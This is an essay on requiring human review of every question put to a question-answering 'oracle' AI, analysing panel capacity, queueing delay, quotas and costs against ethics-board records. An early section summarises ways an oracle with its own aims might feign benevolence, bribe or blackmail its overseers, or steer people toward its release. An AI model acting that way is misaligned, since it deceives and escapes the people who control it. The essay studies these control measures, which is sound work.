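# Human review of every question put to a powerful AI: capacity, delay and competitive pressure

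## Question-answering AI and the proposal to vet its questions

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action in the world. Its makers may design it that way from the start, or they may take a more general system and cut it off from everything except a channel for questions and answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Writers on the subject usually have in mind a system far more capable than any person, and the restriction is meant to let people use such a system without giving it control.

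Under prior review, one or more people read each question, and the oracle receives it only if they approve. Follow-up questions go through the same review. *Thinking inside the box*, by the Oxford researchers Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), contains the most detailed early discussion of which questions people should put to an oracle. Most of the ideas about vetting in this section originate in that paper.

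### Why confine a system to answers

The worry behind the proposal is that a very capable system may have goals its makers did not intend. Suppose a hospital wants an AI to reduce deaths on its wards, but the makers specify the goal as reducing the deaths that the hospital records. A system that can act might alter the records or arrange for the sickest patients to go elsewhere. An AI that only answers questions could have the same flaw, but it could only recommend these steps to a manager, who might notice that something was wrong before carrying them out.

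So the restriction adds a delay and a second judgment. It also makes the system easier to monitor, because its only inputs and outputs are questions and answers, and people can keep a copy of them all.

How much safety vetting adds depends on the reviewer. If the oracle has been right a thousand times, the reviewer will probably stop reading closely. And the more useful the oracle is, the more people will want to act on what it tells them, even when they can't follow the reasoning. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom think an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, but for reasons like these they still regard it as potentially dangerous.

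### How a question can be dangerous

An oracle affects the world only through its answers, and it normally answers only when someone asks it a question. Checking the questions is therefore a natural safeguard.

The most obvious danger comes from correct answers. If a government asks how to read its rivals' encrypted messages, or a trading firm asks how to corner the market in some metal, a good enough oracle will give them the answer, and with it a power that nobody else has. This would happen even with a perfectly honest, obedient oracle, so work on making AI systems honest and obedient doesn't solve the problem. That is perhaps the best reason for having someone review the questions.

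Other answers do harm once people hear of them. If a system with a long record of being right were asked which side started a civil war, or whether the founding events of a religion took place, part of the country would reject the answer and part would treat it as a justification for revenge. News that officials had asked the question could be enough to start the quarrel, even without an answer.

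An oracle might also have aims of its own and use its answers to serve them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider several ways it could do this, including feigning benevolence, bribing or blackmailing the people in charge of it, and giving advice whose side effects eventually lead to its release. The wording of the question matters because it determines how much room the oracle has to do this. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among *k* listed options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, or a little over three for ten options. A thousand-word essay carries several thousand bits, enough for flattery, a persuasive argument with a false step, or a design with a flaw that nobody finds until later. An oracle therefore has much less room when asked "Is compound A more stable than compound B?" than when asked "What should we do about antibiotic resistance?"

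### The 2012 proposals for choosing questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom favour narrow questions, answers that people can check, and solutions that people can reverse. They also suggest publishing the intended questions in advance and holding a vote in which each question needs about nine-tenths approval.

Narrowness mostly guards against manipulation, for the reason just given, and so does checkability. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to verify. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may take enormous effort, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. Similarly, a simple program can check a mathematical proof line by line if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. A forecast of the world economy in thirty years can't be checked so easily. Most of the questions people would like to ask fall between these extremes, and people can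 check the answers only for the problems they think to test for. If the question is how to treat a disease, for example, a trial can establish that a drug works and still miss a harm that takes twenty years to appear.

An answer that is easy to check can still be dangerous, though. Someone who asks an oracle how to break into a bank's computers can easily check the answer by trying it. Checking protects the asker from a deceptive oracle, but it doesn't protect the bank.

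Being able to reverse a decision limits the damage, whatever its source. If an oracle proposes a new timetable for a city's trains and it works badly, the city can go back to the old one. But if the oracle proposes releasing a genetically modified mosquito that spreads its genes through the wild population, the release may be impossible to reverse.

The list and the vote are aimed at the other dangers, those of power and conflict. A group that wanted to use an oracle against everyone else would have to make its aim public beforehand and then win support from well beyond its own members. But publishing a question about whether a particular change would make a virus spread more easily would suggest the change to anyone who hadn't thought of it, and publishing an inflammatory question would start the quarrel sooner. A working version would presumably need exceptions for such cases, and someone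 would have to decide on them out of public view.

The nine-tenths threshold makes the panel less likely to approve dangerous questions, but also less likely to approve harmless ones. Suppose a panel has ten members, at least nine of whom must approve a question, and each member independently approves it with probability *p*. The panel then approves it with probability 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰. If each member has an even chance of approving a dangerous question, the panel approves it about 1% of the time, compared with 38% under a simple majority of six. If each member has a 90% chance of approving a harmless question, the panel approves it only 74% of the time, so it rejects about a quarter of harmless questions.

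That calculation depends heavily on the members making their errors independently. Ten people with similar training who read the same two-page summary may well all miss the same thing, in which case ten votes are not much better than one. The threshold also gives any two members a veto, which they could use for reasons unrelated to safety.

Each of these precautions takes people's time. If questions must be narrow, a project that might have asked one broad question now has to ask forty small ones. Someone has to check the answers, and people need time to read the published list and object. Voters also have to read each question before they vote on it, and if ten people spend half an hour each on one question, its review takes five person-hours. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom leave the design of the institution open and do not calculate how many questions it could handle, although they warn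 that a race between developers would put precautions under strain.

### Questions, answers, actions and releases

A reviewer could examine the question, the answer, or how someone uses the answer. People often treat these as the same task, but they require rather different work.

Because a human writes the question, a reviewer can refuse it without reading anything from a system that may be trying to persuade them. This advantage shrinks with follow-up questions, because an earlier answer may have shaped what the asker wants to know next. The reviewer must also guess what the answer will be like. This is easy enough for ordinary questions, but people would build a very capable oracle precisely because it can find answers that nobody expects. An innocent question about fertiliser chemistry might produce something the asker never wanted.

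Reviewers who read the answer don't have to guess what the AI will say. But they are exposed to whatever the answer contains, and the review usually takes longer, since a two-line question can produce a two-hundred-page design. Reviewing the use means observing what people do with the answer in a laboratory or a ministry. This lets reviewers catch harms that nobody could have foreseen from the text, but by then the asker already has the knowledge and may not welcome an inspection.

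The discussion below covers the review of questions. It includes the review of answers only where this adds to the reviewers' load, as it does whenever the rules require someone to check an answer before the asker can rely on it.

Vetting an oracle's questions differs from two similar kinds of approval. The first is permission for the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by acting, for instance by running commands on a computer. Some agents wait for a person's permission before certain steps. That person sees a specific act, such as deleting a folder, and the act takes effect as soon as it is approved. Approving a question to an oracle produces only text, which a person still has to act on. The second is approval of a model's release. A company or a regulator makes one decision about one model, based largely on tests, and that decision covers every question anyone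 later asks, so no one reviews the questions individually. A regulator might face a few dozen such decisions a year, which is a manageable number.

The boundary between oracles and agents is less firm than these definitions suggest. A programmer could write a short script that asks an oracle a question, carries out whatever it recommends, reports the result and asks what to do next. Together, the script and the unaltered oracle behave as an agent. Requiring a person to approve every question, including follow-ups, breaks this loop or at least slows it to the speed of the person. So prior review stops dangerous questions and also keeps people from turning the oracle into an agent.

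### The distance from everyday use

Nobody currently uses the leading AI systems in anything like this way. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a Japanese-language recap of its developer conference, reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users and announces agents that can hold continuing roles. An older figure is available for the number of messages. Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reports that in August 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, they sent it more than 3 billion messages a day, or about 35,000 a second. If reviewers spent one minute on each message, it would take more than six million of them, each working an eight-hour shift, to review one day's messages.

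Requests from other programs add to the load. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that traffic through Google's interfaces for outside software had grown by 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. A token is the unit of text these models process, on average about three-quarters of an English word.

No one proposes reviewing everyday requests, such as those for recipes, so these totals are not a fair objection to the proposal. The most capable systems might warrant review, and perhaps only a few hundred people would be allowed to use them. Access would work more like access to a large telescope, where astronomers apply for time and most expect to wait.

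But even a few users can now send an AI a very large number of questions. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports OpenAI's chief executive as saying that the heaviest user at the company goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. A person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need around 2,500 years to read that much. Presumably most of it is code and documents that programs pass back and forth, often repeatedly, and only a small part would count as questions. Even if questions made up only one token in a thousand, reading a month of that user's questions would take two and a half years.

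A review panel faces a problem of capacity before it reaches the harder problem of judgment. How many questions can it review properly in a day, and what do people lose while the rest wait? If the wait is long, will rival developers and states skip the review, and will impatient staff inside the institution bypass it? If the panel reviews only some of the questions, by sorting them by risk, picking them at random or applying different levels of approval, will it still stop the dangerous ones?

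## How many questions a committee can vet

A panel's throughput is the number of questions it finishes in a day at the depth its rules require. It depends on how many hours members have for reading and on the review time of each question, which is the working time spent on it by everyone who must read it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) covers patent offices, courts and journals that receive growing numbers of AI-assisted submissions, but its basic constraint applies to any panel. The number of submissions multiplied by the review time of each must not exceed the reviewer time available. If it does, the panel has to let questions pile up or read them less carefully.

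### A panel of twelve

Nobody has published review times for an oracle's questions, so the numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose a panel has 12 reviewers, and each has 5 hours a day for reading after meetings, training and correspondence, which gives the panel 60 hours a day. If three reviewers spend an hour each on every question, the panel can vet 60 ÷ 3 = 20 questions a day, or 5,000 in a year of 250 working days.

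The result depends heavily on the rules. If one person could decide on a question in ten minutes, the same panel would finish 360 a day. If all 12 had to spend an hour reading each question, it would finish 5.

When every member votes on every question, the size of the panel doesn't affect throughput, which equals the hours one member has divided by the time that member needs per question. A panel of 100 would also finish 5 a day. The nine-tenths vote that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest has the same limit. Extra reviewers raise throughput only if the panel can divide the questions among them.

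### How delay depends on utilisation

Utilisation is the number of questions arriving divided by the number the panel can finish in the same period. If a panel can finish 20 questions a day, delays become very long as arrivals approach 20 a day.

Under Little's law, the average number of pending questions is L = λW, where λ is the average number arriving per day and W is the average number of days from submission to decision. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof of the law, which Little first proved in 1961. If A is the area under a graph of the number of pending questions over T days, the average number pending is A/T. A is also the total number of days the questions spent waiting, so if N questions arrived, the average delay is A/N. The arrival rate is N/T, and multiplying it by the average delay gives A/T, the average number pending.

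The law holds whatever order the panel takes questions in. An institution that knows two of the quantities can calculate the third, so it can find the average delay without timing individual questions. If 15 questions arrive each day and 60 are usually pending, the average delay is four days.

Now treat the whole panel as a single unit that finishes μ questions a day on average. Suppose that questions arrive at random, independently of one another, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. A new question finds L others ahead of it on average. The panel needs 1/μ of a day for each of those and another 1/μ for the new one, so

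W = (L + 1)/μ.

Replacing L with λW and rearranging gives

W = 1/(μ − λ).

The mean delay is therefore one divided by the spare capacity. With μ = 20, it rises as follows (the days are working days of five review hours):

| Questions arriving per day | Utilisation | Mean delay | Average number pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1 days | 1 |
| 18 | 90% | 0.5 days | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 day | 19 |
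| 19.8 | 99% | 5 days | 99 |
| 25 | 125% | grows without limit | grows by 5 a day |

Going from 18 to 19 questions a day doubles the average delay, and going from 19 to 19.8 multiplies it by five. At 19 a day, if the panel reviews questions in order of arrival, about one in twenty takes more than three days.

If 25 questions arrive each day, the backlog keeps growing, so the wait has no stable average. After 20 working days, about 100 questions are pending, and a new one waits five working days while the panel clears them. After a year, the backlog reaches about 1,250 questions and the wait exceeds 60 working days.

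The single queue is a simplification, because 12 reviewers in groups of three would work on four questions at once. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) gives a formula for several servers working in parallel. The mean wait is the probability that all of them are busy divided by the spare capacity, and the total delay is that wait plus the review time. If each of the four groups finishes 5 questions a day, the mean delay is 0.59 days at 18 arrivals a day, 1.09 at 19 and 5.09 at 19.8. The simplification therefore matters mainly when the panel is quiet. At 10 arrivals a day, the mean delay is about 0.22 days rather than the single-queue estimate of 0.1, because each question takes an hour to read even if a group is free.

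A panel that runs close to its limit also falls behind when members take ordinary absences. At 18 arrivals a day, the full panel decides a question in half a day on average. If two of the 12 members go on leave, the remaining ten have 50 hours a day between them and finish 16.7 questions, fewer than arrive. In two weeks the backlog grows by about 13 questions, which the full panel then needs more than another week to clear.

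For these reasons the institution should probably set a limit well below the theoretical capacity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, with separate limits by level of risk. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. An oracle's operators could similarly hold back low-priority questions. The delay formula can be used to set the limit. To keep the mean delay at half a day, the limit must be two questions a day below the panel's capacity.

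### Uneven questions and uneven arrivals

Two panels with the same throughput can have very different delays if one of them gets a more uneven mix of questions. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, explain this with Kingman's formula, a standard approximation for the mean time a task waits before anyone starts on it:

wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × mean review time.

Here ρ is utilisation, and the "mean review time" is the average time one question occupies the whole panel, a twentieth of a day in the example. c_s² and c_a² measure how uneven the review times and the gaps between arrivals are, respectively. Each is the variance divided by the square of the mean, and both equal 1 in the simple model above. The approximation is most accurate when the panel is close to capacity.

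At 19 arrivals a day, the formula gives a wait of 0.95 days, and adding the review itself gives the one day shown in the table. If every question took the same time to review, c_s² would be zero and the wait would fall by half. But suppose nine questions in ten need 1.5 person-hours and the tenth needs 16.5, perhaps because it concerns an unfamiliar area of biology. The average is still three person-hours, so throughput stays at 20 a day, but c_s² is now 2.25 and the wait is about a day and a half. If questions also come in bursts, say before funding deadlines or after a surprising answer, c_a² might be 4, and the wait would be about three days.

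Quiet periods can't make up for busy ones. While the panel works on a long question, others accumulate. When it gets several short questions, it may run out of work, but it can't save the idle hours for later.

Bartolucci and Vivo mainly compare work done by hand with AI-drafted work that people then check. In their illustration, a task done by hand takes an hour with little variation. The AI-drafted version takes 51 minutes on average, but an error sometimes slips through and causes a lot of extra work later. With one task arriving every two hours, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 for AI-drafted work. The lower average outweighs the greater variation only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. So a panel that shortens its typical review could still make askers wait longer if the change produces a few very long cases.

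Revised questions also add to a panel's workload. A panel will often ask for clearer wording or a narrower scope before it decides, and it must then review the question again. If a quarter of all reviews end in such a request, and a revised question takes as long to review as a new one, a panel that completes 20 reviews a day can settle only 15 questions a day.

### Meetings and quorums

So far the reviewers have worked every day and read separately, but many committees decide at meetings. Suppose the same 12 people meet for one five-hour day each month and spend 15 minutes together on each question. Each question still takes three person-hours of review, but the committee finishes 20 questions a month instead of 20 a day. A question also waits an average of about 15 calendar days for the next meeting, even if nothing else is pending. If the agenda is full, it waits another month.

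A quorum, the minimum number of members who must attend, adds further delay. Suppose each of the 12 members can attend with probability 0.8, independently. The committee then misses a quorum of seven at about 2% of meetings and a quorum of nine at about 21%, and each time every question on the agenda waits for the next meeting. Delay also grows when three people read a question separately and all must finish before a decision. If each takes a day on average to get to it, with the same exponential spread as before, the slowest takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 days on average, or about 1.8.

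Research ethics boards, which review plans for studies on people, give some idea of how long committee approval takes. Riskier plans generally go to a meeting of the full board. In the older accreditation figures in Relias Media's *Data driven*, studies took an average of 25 days to reach such a meeting and nearly 49 to get final approval. *2021 metrics for academic organizations* reports a median of 43.5 days to full-board approval. The University of Michigan (2026) reports a median of about 55 days for full-committee review in its 2025 financial year, down from 157.5 in 2022.

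These figures include more than time spent in a queue. Michigan's count the time researchers take to change their applications, and about half of the total in the accreditation figures comes after the board has met, so more reviewers would shorten only part of the delay. Meetings also explain only part of it. According to Mount Sinai's *Q3 July to September 2025 Quarterly Report*, new studies took a median of 60 days with the full board and 36 by the expedited route, which normally needs no meeting. Expedited studies are usually simpler, which accounts for some of the 24-day difference. An application to an ethics board is also much longer than most questions to an oracle would be. Still, even the expedited route took five weeks, far longer than it takes to read an application.

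### Yes-or-no answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom prefer narrow questions, which add to the panel's workload. The less each answer may contain, the greater the increase.

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities. Suppose a chemist wants to know which of 1,000 compounds is the most stable. The oracle could name it in answer to an open question, but with yes-or-no answers the chemist needs at least ten questions, because it takes ten halvings to reduce 1,000 possibilities to one (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The chemist might begin with "Is the most stable compound among the first 500 on this list?" and continue with whichever half contains it. Each question depends on the previous answer, so if each takes a working day to approve, the search takes ten working days.

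The chemist could ask all ten questions at once by numbering the compounds and asking for each binary digit of the winner's number. But a reviewer can learn very little from a question like "Is the fourth digit a one?" by itself, so the panel would have to treat the ten as a single request.

Simpler questions are easier to judge, but the chemist has to ask more of them. Finding the most stable of 1,000 compounds through questions such as "Is compound A more stable than compound B?" takes 999 comparisons, since each rules out only one compound. At 20 a day, reviewing these questions would occupy the whole panel for 50 working days.

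Long answers require even more questions. A thousand-word essay can easily carry 5,000 bits of information, which would take 5,000 yes-or-no questions, or a year of the panel's work, to obtain. With ten options per question, it would take about 1,500 questions and 75 working days. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because an asker rarely needs every detail of an essay and a few well-chosen questions may be enough. But most of the details in a design or a proof do matter.

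If ten narrow questions replace one broad one, reviewers would need to cut review time from three person-hours to 18 person-minutes per question to break even. That seems possible for questions that stand alone. In a series, though, reviewers also need to know what came before, since someone could split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose each of the three readers needs six minutes for a new question and one more minute for every earlier question in the series. A series of ten would take each reader 105 minutes, compared with an hour for the single broad question. A series of forty would take each reader 17 hours, because the time spent on earlier questions grows roughly with the square of the series' length. That is 51 person-hours in total, most of a day's work for the entire panel.

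So it is hard to have both very narrow answers and careful human review of every question.

### When the load keeps growing

A panel with plenty of spare capacity today may not have it for long. Naito considers a load that grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount. Let *s* be capacity divided by load at the start, *g* the annual growth rate of the load, and *a* the amount added to capacity each year as a fraction of the original. The load reaches capacity at the time *t* when

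(1 + *g*)ᵗ = *s*(1 + *at*).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*t* ln(1 + *g*) = ln *s* + ln(1 + *at*).

The left side grows in proportion to time, while the right side grows more and more slowly, as the logarithm of time. If the panel starts with spare capacity, the right side is larger at first, but the left side eventually overtakes it and stays larger.

The time until overload depends on the logarithm of starting capacity, so even a large increase in capacity delays the overload relatively little. If nothing else adds to capacity, doubling it delays the overload by ln 2/ln(1 + *g*) years, or 2.6 years if the load grows 30% a year. At the same growth rate, permanently cutting the load by 95% would delay it by 11.4 years. Slowing the load's growth has a more lasting effect. Reducing growth from 30% to 15% a year would nearly double the remaining time, and if the load stopped growing,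 the overload would never come.

In the example, suppose the panel of 12 starts with 10 questions a day and the number grows by 30% a year. With no new staff, arrivals reach the panel's capacity of 20 a day after 2.6 years. If the institution adds three reviewers every year, arrivals reach capacity after a little more than six years. By the tenth year the panel has 42 reviewers and can finish 70 questions a day, but about 138 arrive. Delay rises steeply near full capacity, so askers would notice longer waits well before these dates.

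The mathematics is elementary, as Naito acknowledges, and I see no way around it if the two growth patterns hold. I am much less sure that real institutions follow them. Naito calls his capacity constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the 30% is an illustration, not an estimate. He does cite signs of rapid growth. In December 2025, for example, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting. But one month's jump doesn't establish a yearly rate, and growth of 30% a year can't continue forever.

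### Can the institution hire more reviewers?

Naito answers this objection by arguing that hiring adds capacity linearly at best, while the load can compound. The claim about hiring is too strong, because an organisation with a growing budget can increase its staff by a percentage each year, at least for a while. Naito's own analysis covers this case. If capacity grows as fast as the load, the panel never becomes overloaded. If the panel starts with twice the capacity it needs, and capacity grows by 20% a year while the load grows by 30%, it becomes overloaded after 8.7 years.

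A single large expansion may also help more than the logarithm suggests. Going from 12 reviewers to 120 would absorb almost nine years of 30% annual growth in the load, which is a long time in this field. If the load doubled every year, the same expansion would absorb only 3.3 years of growth.

Larger panels also have shorter delays at the same utilisation. If arrivals and capacity both double, from 19 and 20 questions a day to 38 and 40, utilisation stays at 95% but the mean delay falls from a day to half a day, because spare capacity doubles from one question a day to two.

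The harder limit is probably the supply of suitable people. A reviewer of questions about viruses has to know enough virology to guess what a capable oracle might answer, and the institution has to trust that person with dangerous material. Existing reviewers also have to spend time training newcomers, so a rapid expansion may reduce throughput at first. Hiring is a good way to handle a moderate load, but it only postpones the overload if the load doubles every year or two. Automated help might raise each reviewer's throughput, but it also only postpones the overload unless it keeps improving.

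### Can the institution limit who asks?

The other, stronger objection is that Naito's argument assumes anyone can file a patent application or submit a paper. He explicitly excludes cases in which the institution controls its own caseload, such as a hospital where a fixed medical staff uses AI for diagnosis. An oracle with a small group of approved users looks much more like the hospital than the patent office.

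Its operators could set quotas. If 90 people may each submit one question a week, 18 questions arrive per working day, and the panel of 12 decides on each one in half a day on average. Spreading the submissions evenly over the week would shorten the wait further. Admitting ten more people would bring arrivals to 20 a day and use up all the spare capacity, so the number of users has to stay fixed unless the panel grows.

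Limiting access to a small group will not keep the number of questions low without a quota on questions as well. OpenAI's heaviest internal user shows how much text one person can exchange with an AI system, and an asker with AI tools could draft hundreds of questions in an afternoon.

In Naito's simulations, when the review time per item stayed constant, a limit on submissions prevented overload for all 30 simulated years, while 94.5% of runs without one ended in overload. This is only weak evidence that such limits work, because the result follows almost directly from his assumptions. Every run began with the institution at half capacity or less, and the limit allowed volume to double at most, so the load could never exceed capacity.

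His more informative point is that people limited to a few submissions have a reason to put more into each one. An asker with one question a week will tend to attach long background documents and ask for several things at once. If the average review time rises from three person-hours to four, the panel's throughput falls from 20 to 15 questions a day, too few for the 90 askers it could previously serve. The panel therefore needs to limit the length of questions as well as their number, or set the quota in reviewer hours.

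Quotas also hide some of the waiting from the panel. If the askers want to submit 50 questions a day but may submit only 18, the other 32 never enter the queue, and the recorded delay stays at half a day. If demand grew by 30% a year from 20 questions a day while capacity stayed the same, the panel could admit only about 7% of it after ten years. The operators would then have to decide which questions to admit, and the loss from excluded questions would add to the loss from delayed ones.

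## What is lost while a question waits

A two-day wait can make an answer useless or leave its value unchanged, depending on what the asker wants to do with it and whether something else would have held up the work anyway.

### How answers lose value with time

Some answers lose their value if they come late. Suppose a health ministry asks which measures would best slow an outbreak in which the number of cases doubles every three days. If there are 100 cases when the ministry submits the question, there will be about 160 after two days and 400 after six, and measures that would have worked at first may no longer be enough. If a hospital asks for help during an attack on its computers, the answer may be worthless by the next morning.

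If a cure for a common disease would save ten lives a day, getting it two days late means 20 more deaths, and getting it 20 days late means 200. Each day of delay adds the same number of deaths, whereas in the outbreak each day adds more than the one before.

Delaying a request for a mathematical proof usually does very little harm. Mathematicians who have waited eighty years for a proof can wait another week, unless someone needs it for a purpose with a deadline, such as finding out whether a bank's encryption is safe.

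To judge how urgent a question is, the panel has to ask what the answer is for, because the subject alone doesn't settle it. Askers have a reason to exaggerate the urgency, so the panel could have them name the date by which they will use the answer and later check whether they did.

Research ethics boards have shown that reviewers can work much faster on urgent cases. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* compares 28 COVID-19 studies from 2020 with 443 ordinary ones from 2019. The median time from a complete submission to a decision was 10.5 days for the COVID-19 studies and 98 days for the others. The committees themselves took 8 days of that time for the COVID-19 studies and 50 for the others. *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* reports that the World Health Organization's committee gave its first decision after about six working days on average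 during an Ebola epidemic. Studies that went to the full committee took about 19 working days to get final approval, including seven days when the committee was waiting for a reply.

Even the Dutch fast lane would be too slow for many questions whose answers quickly lose their value. In 10.5 days, an outbreak that doubles every three days grows more than elevenfold. A fast lane also helps only while few questions go through it, because a panel with fixed hours can review one question sooner only by delaying others.

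### Chains of questions

Work that proceeds by follow-up questions suffers most from delay. If each of 20 questions depends on the answer to the last, and each approval takes two working days, the chain takes 40 working days, or eight weeks. Without review, the same work might take an afternoon. If the panel sends back a quarter of all submissions for rewording, and each revised question waits another two days, the average rises to 53 working days.

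An asker with 20 unrelated questions could submit them together and, if the panel had room, have all the approvals in two days. Even a thousand such questions would delay a research programme by only two days if the panel could take them all at once, whereas a chain of 20 questions, each dependent on the previous answer, would delay it by 40. One can therefore estimate how long review will delay a project from its longest chain of dependent questions, ignoring the total time that all its questions spend waiting.

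An asker can shorten the total wait for a chain of questions by submitting possible follow-ups in advance. With yes-or-no answers, three steps involve one first question, two possible second questions and four possible third ones. If the asker submits all seven at once, the panel can approve three steps in a single wait. A chain of 20 then needs seven waits, or 14 days, but the panel has to review 45 questions instead of 20. This also works only if the asker can guess the follow-ups, which is often impossible when a very capable oracle gives open-ended answers.

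### Questions nobody submits

The panel's records leave out questions blocked by quotas and questions people decide not to ask because the wait for review is too long or the form too tedious.

Medical researchers report that slow ethics review can stop useful studies. In *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines*, a consultant recalls that a hospital withdrew from an international trial because the trial was about to close by the time approval came. The head of a research firm counted at least three recent cases in which foreign collaborators backed out of a study over slow review. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval*, about a project to improve care at several Canadian sites, warns that the cost and delay of approval may discourage low-risk work that would help patients. These complaints come from people with an interest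 in faster approval, and they don't show how common such losses are.

With an oracle, the questions people never submit would probably be the urgent ones and the small exploratory ones. An engineer won't write a two-page justification to find out whether a half-formed idea makes sense, although some good research starts with such ideas. But some of the missing questions would be trivial, and some would be dangerous ones that the askers didn't want anyone to read. Deterring those is a benefit of review that the panel's records also leave out.

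*The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research*, an Australian study, recommends that every ethics board publish its review times for each level of risk. An oracle's operators could do the same, but they would also need to ask users to record the questions they dropped.

### A break-even rule

Delay is worth accepting if the review prevents enough harm. Let *p* be the chance that a question is dangerous, *s* the chance that review stops it if it is, and *H* the harm it would otherwise do. If *D* is the cost of the delay and *R* the cost of the reviewers' time, review pays when

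*p* × *s* × *H* > *D* + *R*.

No one has measured these quantities for an oracle, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose one question in 10,000 is dangerous, each dangerous question would do $1 billion of harm if answered, and review stops 80% of them. Reviewing a question then avoids 0.0001 × 0.8 × $1 billion = $80,000 of harm on average. If the question waits two days, each day of delay costs $10,000, and three reviewers each spend an hour at $200 an hour, the total cost is $20,600. The average harm avoided is almost four times that cost.

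If a dangerous answer would do only $100 million of harm, the same review avoids $8,000 of harm and still costs $20,600, so it no longer pays. The review breaks even when a dangerous answer would do about $258 million of harm.

In this example the reviewers' time accounts for only $600 of the cost, and nearly all the rest comes from delay. A faster panel can therefore change the result:

| Delay | Cost per question | Does it pay at $1 billion of harm? | Does it pay at $100 million? |
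|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | $5,600 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 day | $10,600 | Yes | No |
| 2 days | $20,600 | Yes | No |
| 8 days | $80,600 | No | No |

An institution that employed twice as many reviewers would spend another $600 per question. If that cut the wait from two days to half a day, it would save $15,000 per question. At these prices, the extra reviewers are worth paying for even if they are often idle.

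The rule as written leaves out two costs. One is that each reviewed question delays the ones behind it. When the panel of twelve goes from 18 questions a day to 19, the average number pending rises from 9 to 19, so the extra daily question adds ten days of waiting in total, although its own asker waits only one day. At $10,000 a day, that delay costs $100,000, more than the $80,000 of harm that reviewing the question avoids. Near full capacity, then, a review that looks worthwhile for one question can be a net loss for the group.

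The panel will also refuse some harmless questions, about 26% of them in the earlier example of the nine-tenths vote. If each lost answer was worth $250,000, those mistakes would cost about $65,000 per question, enough to make review a net loss even if the harm at stake were $1 billion. Letting askers revise and resubmit would recover part of the lost value but add more delay.

The assumed numbers would be hard to replace with real ones. If 1 question in 10,000 is dangerous, a panel that reviews 5,000 questions a year would receive a dangerous one about once every two years. The panel could work for decades without learning whether it stops 80% of dangerous questions or 40%.

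### What ethics boards' records show

Medical research offers the best available record of what is lost when work needs prior approval. Besides expedited and full-board review, the United States has a third level for some low-risk studies, which are exempt if someone confirms that they qualify. Indiana University compares its own times with 2022 medians from the organisation that accredits review programmes: 10 days for an exempt study, 18 for expedited approval and 42 for the full board.

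Lighter levels of review aren't always quicker. Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report* gives a median of 62 days for new expedited studies and 59 for the full board, though a year earlier the figures were 42 and 55. When researchers sent the same study to 68 hospitals, according to Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, different boards assigned it to all three levels. Approval took between 1 and 303 days, with a median of 30 for expedited review and 25 for the full board. One of the researchers was surprised by this, but a full board has a fixed meeting date, whereas an expedited file can wait until one busy person gets to it.

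Much of this waiting ends in plain approval. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes two study plans that went to 34 German boards. The median time to a final vote was 38.5 days, the longest was 130, and no board objected. All the boards that reviewed the Canadian project also approved it without changes.

A run of approvals is weak evidence about whether review is worthwhile, because if one submission in 10,000 is dangerous, a panel well worth having will still approve nearly everything. These cases do count against repeated review, though. Nineteen boards reviewed the first German plan, and it is hard to believe that the nineteenth added much protection.

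### Does delay cost lives?

Some critics have tried to count the people who die while research waits for approval. In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker made the popular version of the argument, writing that delaying an effective treatment by even one year could mean death, suffering or disability for millions (reported in *Steven Pinker and the Price of Bioethics*, Clinical Research News, 2015). Whitney and Schneider had published a more careful version in 2011, which Hunter restates and criticises in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (2015).

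Whitney and Schneider's example is ISIS-2, a trial of drugs against blood clots in people having heart attacks. American hospitals had to obtain full informed consent and enrolled patients much more slowly than British ones. Whitney and Schneider estimate that the slower enrollment delayed the result by eight months. They multiply 19,633 eligible American patients a month by a 5.6% reduction in mortality, by eight months, and by the 75% of patients who would have received the treatment. These rounded figures give about 6,600 lives lost, and they report 6,538.

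The argument from such estimates to less review has four premises:

1. Review delays research.
2. Some of that research leads to treatments that save lives.
3. With less review, those treatments would reach patients sooner.
4. More people die because of the delay than review protects.

Good evidence shows that review delays research, although the amount is disputed. Hunter cites an average of 77 days in New South Wales in 2012, with applications spending 45 days with the committee and 32 with the researchers. In *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, Pearce (2026) answers a critic, Min-Fu Tsan, who maintains that no data show that boards delay trials. Pearce's best counterexample is a project that cut one board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. He also cites a stroke trial in which a median of 784 days passed between the first submission to a regulator and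 the opening of a site, but that figure covers much more than ethics review.

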